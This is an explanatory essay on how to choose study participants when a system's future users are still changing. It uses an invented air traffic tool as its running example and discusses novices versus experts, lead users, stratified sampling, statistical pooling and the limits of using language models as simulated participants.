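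Surveys can ask people how much AI helps them over time, but the answers combine changes in their skills and jobs with changes in the AI. The median respondent in METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Better AI, more practice and faulty memory could each explain part of the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether their estimates keep rising but not whether they or the AI had improved.

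## Choosing participants for a system whose users are still changing

A complex system can take years to enter service, so researchers have to choose participants before anyone knows exactly who the users will be. They can still choose sensibly if they write down what they expect those users to be like and work out which parts of the task depend on expertise before deciding whom to recruit.

In an imaginary example, a control centre plans to introduce a new air traffic tool in 2032. Controllers today direct aircraft by radioing headings, speeds and altitudes to pilots. With the new tool, every flight has a planned path that sets its position and altitude at each moment, and controllers change these paths on a screen. The tool highlights any stretch where two aircraft would come too close.

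### Describing the future users

The usual starting point is a context-of-use analysis, which according to the National Academies covers the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the situations that can arise, and the wider organisation. Researchers gather most of this by watching people work and interviewing them. Specialists agree that designers need such an analysis, but developers of AI systems seldom do one. Defence buyers write a similar document, the target audience description, about the people who will operate and maintain new equipment.

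A description of today's controllers would not be enough for the imaginary centre, which expects to have two kinds of controller in 2032 (all entries are invented):

| | Retrained from today's system | Trained on the tool from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff | 40% to 70% | 30% to 60% |
| Directing traffic by radio | Skilled, but losing practice | Learned for emergencies only |
| Working with planned paths | New to them | Routine |
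| Habits to unlearn | Many | Few |
| Experience with AI | Varied | Extensive |

The observation and interviews might take several weeks, and they cover only the present job. The entries about 2032 are forecasts, so the team should also talk to the people who plan hiring and training, because they decide which skills the centre will keep teaching.

Giving the shares as ranges shows what the team doesn't know. The team can estimate the tool's effect on each kind of controller separately and reweight the results once it knows how many of each kind the centre employs.

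### Where expertise matters

Expertise matters more at some steps of a task than at others. The decision ladder, a model by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, divides a task into steps, and van Paassen and colleagues use it to choose participants. For each step, they ask how novices and experts would differ and whether the experiment resembles the real work. The last column below applies their reasoning to the imaginary tool.

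| Step | With today's displays | With the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Activation: noticing that something needs attention | Little difference, because the displays are steady and clear | Even less, because the tool highlights conflicts |
| Observation: gathering information | Experts know where to look | Experts lose most of this advantage, because the information has moved |
| Identification: understanding the situation | Experts see flows and groups of aircraft, while novices take them one by one | The tool does much of this for both |
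| Interpretation: comparing the situation with the goal | Experts have a clearer idea of good traffic flow | Experts may object to paths that break up the flow |
| Evaluation: reconsidering the goal, for example when a storm closes a runway | Novices' decisions are probably not valid | No change |
| Task definition: deciding what to change | Experts recognise a solution, while novices have to work one out | The tool shows changes that avoid conflicts, but experts better judge whether an aircraft can fly them |
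| Procedure: planning the actions | Experts follow routines | Everyone has to learn new routines |
| Execution: carrying out the actions | Experts are used to the radio | Everyone uses a mouse, which takes little practice |

People can skip steps such as evaluation, and an expert who recognises a familiar situation may go straight from seeing it to acting. Novices need enough practice to take the same shortcuts in common situations, or the experiment will compare people who act from routine with people who are still working out what to do.

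For the imaginary tool, the table suggests that novices can test how well the screen highlights conflicts and how easily people reshape a path. To find out whether the resulting traffic is well organised and what happens in a storm, the team needs controllers. Van Paassen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about real experiments with planned paths. Because so much of the work is new to everyone, they consider novices suitable for the first evaluations and say that controllers who take part later need a thorough introduction.

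Novices may be better participants than experts when a tool replaces existing practice. If experts keep using their old methods instead of the tool, the study will measure how hard it is to change a habit more than how well people can eventually work with the tool.

This argument is plausible, but van Paassen and colleagues did not test whose first-day results better predict how controllers work after a year with a new tool. It also applies better to people who train on the tool from the start than to retrained controllers, whose old habits will affect how they use it for at least the first few months. The centre could therefore test designs with novices to choose between them, and with today's controllers to plan the changeover.

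A decision-ladder analysis takes perhaps a few days with someone who knows the job. Its main weaknesses are that it depends on the analyst's judgement and doesn't estimate how large any difference will be. It also leaves out stakes and temperament, which can affect how people use a tool at every step.

### Testing students first and professionals later

One way to save professionals' time is to show them only designs that have already done well with other people. *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, by Wong, Bennett and colleagues, describes a plan to do this at a US Navy research centre but reports no results. One of their two prototypes helps people plan missions for uncrewed vehicles. College students will take part in large numbers, alongside Navy civilians who know the field and active-duty sailors with real-world experience. Studies with the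 three groups will run nearly in parallel, and promising results will go to the sailors for validation.

They also intend to write several scenarios, because realistic planning tasks could take weeks and realistic locations can make a scenario classified. An open version covers disaster relief, a restricted one covers the defence of a base, and a classified one comes from the Navy's own training. If students do the disaster-relief version and sailors do the classified one, a difference in results could come from the people or the task. Giving some sailors the disaster-relief version as well would help separate these effects.

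In *The Importance of Assessing Both Expert and Non-Expert Populations*, Mitroff, Siritzky and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar cycle, in which researchers take a problem from professional practice, explore it with students and return to professionals with the best ideas. Their example is three-dimensional breast images, which help radiologists find more cancers but take longer to read than flat ones. In a simplified search task, radiologists and students both found more targets, raised fewer false alarms and took longer with three-dimensional images. Mitroff's team then applied for funding to investigate what slows people down, first by studying students and then by testing the most promising results on radiologists.

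The reviewers doubted that results from novices would apply to radiologists. Mitroff and colleagues use this as an example of how a funding panel can block such research. The matching results gave good reason to think students could reveal some causes of slow reading, and the plan included checking the findings with radiologists. But students would help little in finding causes that depend on knowing anatomy.

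The greater danger is that a good idea never reaches the professionals. Suppose the air traffic team tests ten designs on students and gives the best three to controllers. If the students' results are unrelated to the controllers', the best design for controllers has only a 30% chance of being among those three. The team can guard against this by also giving controllers one or two designs that did badly with students. If controllers do well with those, students' results are a poor way to choose designs for controllers.

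Mitroff and colleagues argue that researchers should test non-experts even when experts are plentiful, because testing only experts can't show what training adds or whom to select for it. They describe a study in which orthodontists judged the symmetry of faces more accurately than students did. Airport security officers worked as slowly as the orthodontists but were less accurate, so professional care alone probably didn't explain the orthodontists' advantage. All three groups judged the symmetry of dot patterns equally well. A study of the air traffic tool could use ship traffic controllers as a comparison group similar to the security officers.

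### Trainees, trained novices and lead users

Armed forces can test a new system with cadets, who may be officers by the time it enters service. Cadets are easier to reach than serving crews and will probably resemble future crews in age and experience with AI. However, they haven't done the job yet, and many will go on to do something else. Trainee controllers are a closer match for the air traffic tool, since most who qualify will work as controllers.

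Another option is to train novices until they reach a set standard. The team might require each person to resolve nine out of ten common conflicts within 20 seconds, however long the practice takes. A fixed hour of practice would leave some people fluent and others still struggling, and any difference between designs would partly reflect how quickly people learn them. If 40 novices need an average of eight hours, the team has to pay for 320 hours of practice before the experiment begins.

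Van Paassen and colleagues accept that such training can never approach real expertise, which takes years, but point out that an experiment usually requires only a small part of that expertise. People who don't reach the standard will drop out, leaving a sample of faster learners. This may make the sample more like real controllers, who also have to pass selection and training, but the team should report how many people dropped out.

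Researchers can study habits that are still rare by recruiting lead users. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, recruited 16 professionals who already delegated long tasks to AI, expecting that ordinary users would later face the same problems. Each participant described a months-long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The descriptions for the AI were about twice as long (346 words on average, against 175). Participants gave a colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI detailed steps and rules about when to stop and check in.

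Studying sixteen people for an hour each takes few resources, and a random sample of office workers would have included few people with this experience. But these lead users were software engineers, designers and researchers at one institution, and many write detailed specifications for a living. Petridis and colleagues suggest that less technical people with the same doubts about AI might give it informal instructions or avoid delegating to it. They also expect some of the need for step-by-step instructions to disappear as AI improves. So lead users may have problems that most people never encounter.

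### Sampling a changing workforce

If skill and AI experience could both change a tool's effect, the team can use a stratified sample, recruiting a set number of people for each combination of the two. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues used a stratified sample in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) to test an AI customer-service agent on Americans of different ages who spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. They aimed for about 40 people in each group. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent completed 49% of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 41% for African American Vernacular English speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%.

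A sample with few older people could easily have missed that the gap was more than twice as wide for them. But Seshadri and colleagues found only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English. With this method, the rarest group usually determines how long recruitment takes. For the air traffic tool, the rarest group might be experienced controllers who use AI every day.

No single sample stays up to date, so the team also has to repeat the test. Keeping an old version of the tool lets the team separate changes in the people from changes in the tool. Suppose that controllers handle 70% of test conflicts well with the first version in 2030. In 2032, the team randomly assigns controllers to the first version or a new one, and they handle 76% well with the first version and 85% with the new one. If the team recruited controllers in the same way both times and used equally hard conflicts,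 nine points of the 15-point gain come from the new version and six from changes in the controllers. Retesting some of the same people would show whether they had learned or whether better controllers had joined.

This requires the old version to remain available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from an earlier study of the same tasks, but its developer had retired it. A team that depends on another company's AI should find out in advance how long the model will stay available. People accustomed to the new version may also do worse when they return to the old one, which would make the workforce look less skilled than it is.

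### Getting more from a few experts

When only a handful of experts can take part, each of them can try both designs. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 126 people if each tries only one design. If everyone tries both and a person's two scores are strongly correlated (0.7), about 21 people are enough. Fewer people are needed because each person is compared with themselves, which removes differences in general ability. But people carry over what they learn from the first design to the second. Varying the order helps, but not if one design teaches people much more than the other.

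Researchers can also combine a new study with an earlier one. Suppose that an earlier experiment found that the tool improved scores by 5 points, with a standard error of 3, and a new one with fewer controllers finds an improvement of 7 points, with a standard error of 4. The new study alone leaves a 95% interval from −0.8 to 14.8. A Bayesian analysis can use the earlier result as its starting point and weight each estimate by one over its squared standard error:

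(5/3² + 7/4²) / (1/3² + 1/4²) ≈ 5.7,

with an interval from 1.0 to 10.4. The team can now be fairly confident that the tool helps.

This works only if the two studies measure the same effect, which is doubtful when users and tools are changing. To allow for this, the team can give the old result less weight. If the team doubles the old standard error to 6, the combined estimate is 6.4 and the interval runs from −0.1 to 12.9, so the evidence is no longer clear. Researchers should choose the discount before they see the new data, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they want.

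### AI models as simulated participants

Some researchers now ask a language model to answer as a participant would. They describe a person and a situation, and the model predicts what the person would do. This costs very little and appears to solve the shortage of experts, since a model can simulate a thousand controllers as easily as a thousand students.

Simulated participants often get the direction of an effect right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved groups, and they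 recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people.

However, models are much worse at recognising when people show no effect. In the comparison with 156 experiments, they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. More capable models don't necessarily solve this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares Chiron, a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour, with four general-purpose models on 15 studies. The general-purpose models correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the comparisons in which people had shown no effect, while Chiron identified 14. But Chiron also detected fewer real effects, 20 compared with 29 to 31 for the others. The three frontier models misjudged the size of effects by more than the smaller model the researchers had started from did.

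Simulated people's answers vary less than real people's, so even a small difference between two groups looks significant. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) cites growing evidence that training a model to be a good assistant narrows the range of its answers. It also describes models that researchers had adapted to data from pilots of two vaccination trials. The simulated effects largely copied the differences in the pilots, so they didn't provide the size of the treatment effect that the trials were meant to measure.

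### Simulating reliance, workload and usability

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared simulated participants' reliance on an AI with that of real people. In the original study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. On college mathematics questions, people relied on the AI 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 15% of the time when it sounded unsure. One simulated user relied on it 95% of the time when it sounded certain and 83% when it sounded unsure. For another, the figures were 5% and 0%.

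The best of the larger models Wang and Hu tested had an average error of 22.5 percentage points in predicting people's reliance. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would have given an error of about 3.5. They used older open models, so today's best models might do better, but a designer who wants to know how often controllers will accept a suggestion can't assume that without testing controllers.

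Workload forecasts were more accurate in some respects. In *Synthetic TLX*, AI agents did three computer tasks and predicted how 162 people would rate them on the NASA-TLX. The best method's predictions correlated closely with people's ratings (up to 0.83), and the agents correctly predicted that both harder versions of each task would be more demanding than the basic one. But they ranked the two harder versions in the wrong order for two of the three tasks. For example, people found a shopping website with a confusing layout more demanding (201 out of 600) than one with extra steps (158), while the agents predicted 150 and 185. A designer who relied on the forecast would have fixed the extra steps before the confusing layout.

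Simulated users also tend to find their way around too easily. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, report that models completed more tasks than people, took more direct routes and identified fewer places where someone might get stuck. With extra prompting, the models could predict the places people had identified. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated 12 real studies of where people first click on a page. It found misleading clicks, and describing the simulated person in more detail did little to correct them.

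Models have done better as experts inspecting a design. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* reports that an AI found 73% and 77% of the usability problems in two apps, whereas five human experts together found 57% and 63%. This 2025 comparison supports using AI to replace or assist evaluators, but it doesn't show that AI can stand in for users.

Simulations can also be wrong about which traits matter. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with an AI, such as job negotiations, with a parallel study of 290 people. In the simulations, the user's personality strongly influenced the outcome. With real people, the design of the AI mattered much more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. Part of this contrast may come from the human sample. Only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, compared with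 half of the simulated users, so the human study could easily have missed the trait's influence.

Simulated users also represent some groups better than others. In the customer-service experiment, success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Researchers who simulate users therefore still face the problem of choosing participants, because they have to choose a model and check whom it resembles.

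### Combining simulated and real participants

Hullman and colleagues separate exploratory uses of simulation from those that need a reliable estimate. For exploration, researchers can use simulated participants to find confusing instructions and choose designs worth testing. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool for checking a draft study, in which researchers read the simulated participants' reasoning to see whether people from different backgrounds would understand a question as intended. If the simulation is wrong, the team may waste some time, but the findings still come from real participants.

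*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole teams, with a tool that lets researchers describe a mission in words and watch AI agents carry it out on a map. Almutairi and colleagues compared the simulation with a rescue mission that real teams had performed, and asked 12 people how realistic it seemed. Such a tool could help researchers rehearse an experiment, but a simulation can seem realistic and still mispredict how much people will trust an AI teammate.

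For a reliable estimate, Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting simulated answers with real ones. A simple version is

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer),

where the second average covers only people who took part in the real study. Suppose that 1,000 simulated controllers give the tool an average workload of 40. Twenty real controllers average 52, and the simulations of those 20 average 42. The corrected estimate is 40 + (52 − 42) = 50.

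How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts individual differences. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.5, 20 controllers provide at most as much information as about 27 would without the simulation (20/(1 − 0.5²)). With a correlation of 0.8, they provide at most as much as about 56 would. Hullman and colleagues expect modest gains where people's behavior varies a lot.

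The correction also works only for the population the real participants came from. If the 20 people are students, the result is an estimate for students, whatever job the researchers specified in the model's prompt. A model can simulate a controller who trained on the tool from the start, but until such controllers exist, nobody can measure the error in the simulated responses and correct it.

### Objections to a general rule

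In *Toward a Consequential Validity Perspective for Selecting Participant Groups*, Lau and Boring argue that general rules for choosing participants probably don't exist. They tie validity to the decision someone will make with the result, whereas researchers usually treat it as a property of a method or a finding. Under this idea, which they call consequential validity, the same test can be good enough for one decision and not for another.

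Suppose the layout that works best for novices is also best for controllers four times out of five. Testing with novices is then good enough for choosing which prototype to build next month, because a mistake would waste only a few weeks. The same test isn't good enough for choosing the final layout of a control room, because controllers could be stuck with the wrong one for 20 years.

This objection is a good reason to write down the decision before recruiting anyone. General methods are still useful, because the team needs to know which steps depend on expertise and who the users will be. But the objection counts against fixed rules such as "students are acceptable for early tests", because an early test can lead a team to abandon a design for good, and making that decision may require testing with professionals.

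Another objection is that representativeness is the wrong goal for a small study. If one controller in ten strongly distrusts automation, a random sample of eight has a 43% chance of including no such person. A team that wants to know how distrust affects the tool's use would do better to deliberately recruit two distrustful controllers. Its sample would no longer show how common distrust is, but a random sample of eight is too small to show that either.

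Petridis and colleagues defend their choice of 16 lead users similarly: they wanted to understand a new habit in detail, not make claims about a broad population. They stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes. This is a sound way to find out what can happen and why. It becomes a problem when readers turn the result into a percentage, or when researchers choose people who are likely to agree with them. A deliberately varied sample still has to include people for whom the design might fail.

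### What a paper should report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own users only if a paper describes both the participants and the people the system is meant for. A description of future users includes the expected date of use and the assumptions behind the forecast. A description of participants includes their experience with the task and with AI, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how many refused, failed the training or dropped out. The word "expert" is too vague without a definition. Mitroff and colleagues cite a review of 91 sports studies that found eight different definitions of an elite athlete.

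The paper should also report the version of the AI, the dates of the study and any steps of the real task that the researchers removed. If the researchers used simulated participants, they should name the model, include the instructions they gave it and report its answers separately from people's. Otherwise, readers could mistake results from a thousand simulated controllers for evidence from real ones.

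A paper should state whom its findings cover and why. Petridis and colleagues do this well by calling their findings a snapshot, naming their participants' narrow professional background, and predicting which results will hold more widely. They expect people's general beliefs about AI to carry over better than the habit of writing rigid instructions, and they ask for studies that follow the same users over time. Such predictions are more useful than a general warning about small samples because other researchers can test them.

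For the imaginary tool, the statement might read: "Forty novices, trained to a set standard, and 12 controllers from one centre compared two layouts in March 2030. The better layout should also be better for controllers who train on the tool from the start, because the layouts differ only in steps that are new to everyone. The times will not apply to people with months of practice. The study provides no evidence about storms, and any change to how the tool highlights conflicts would require a new test."
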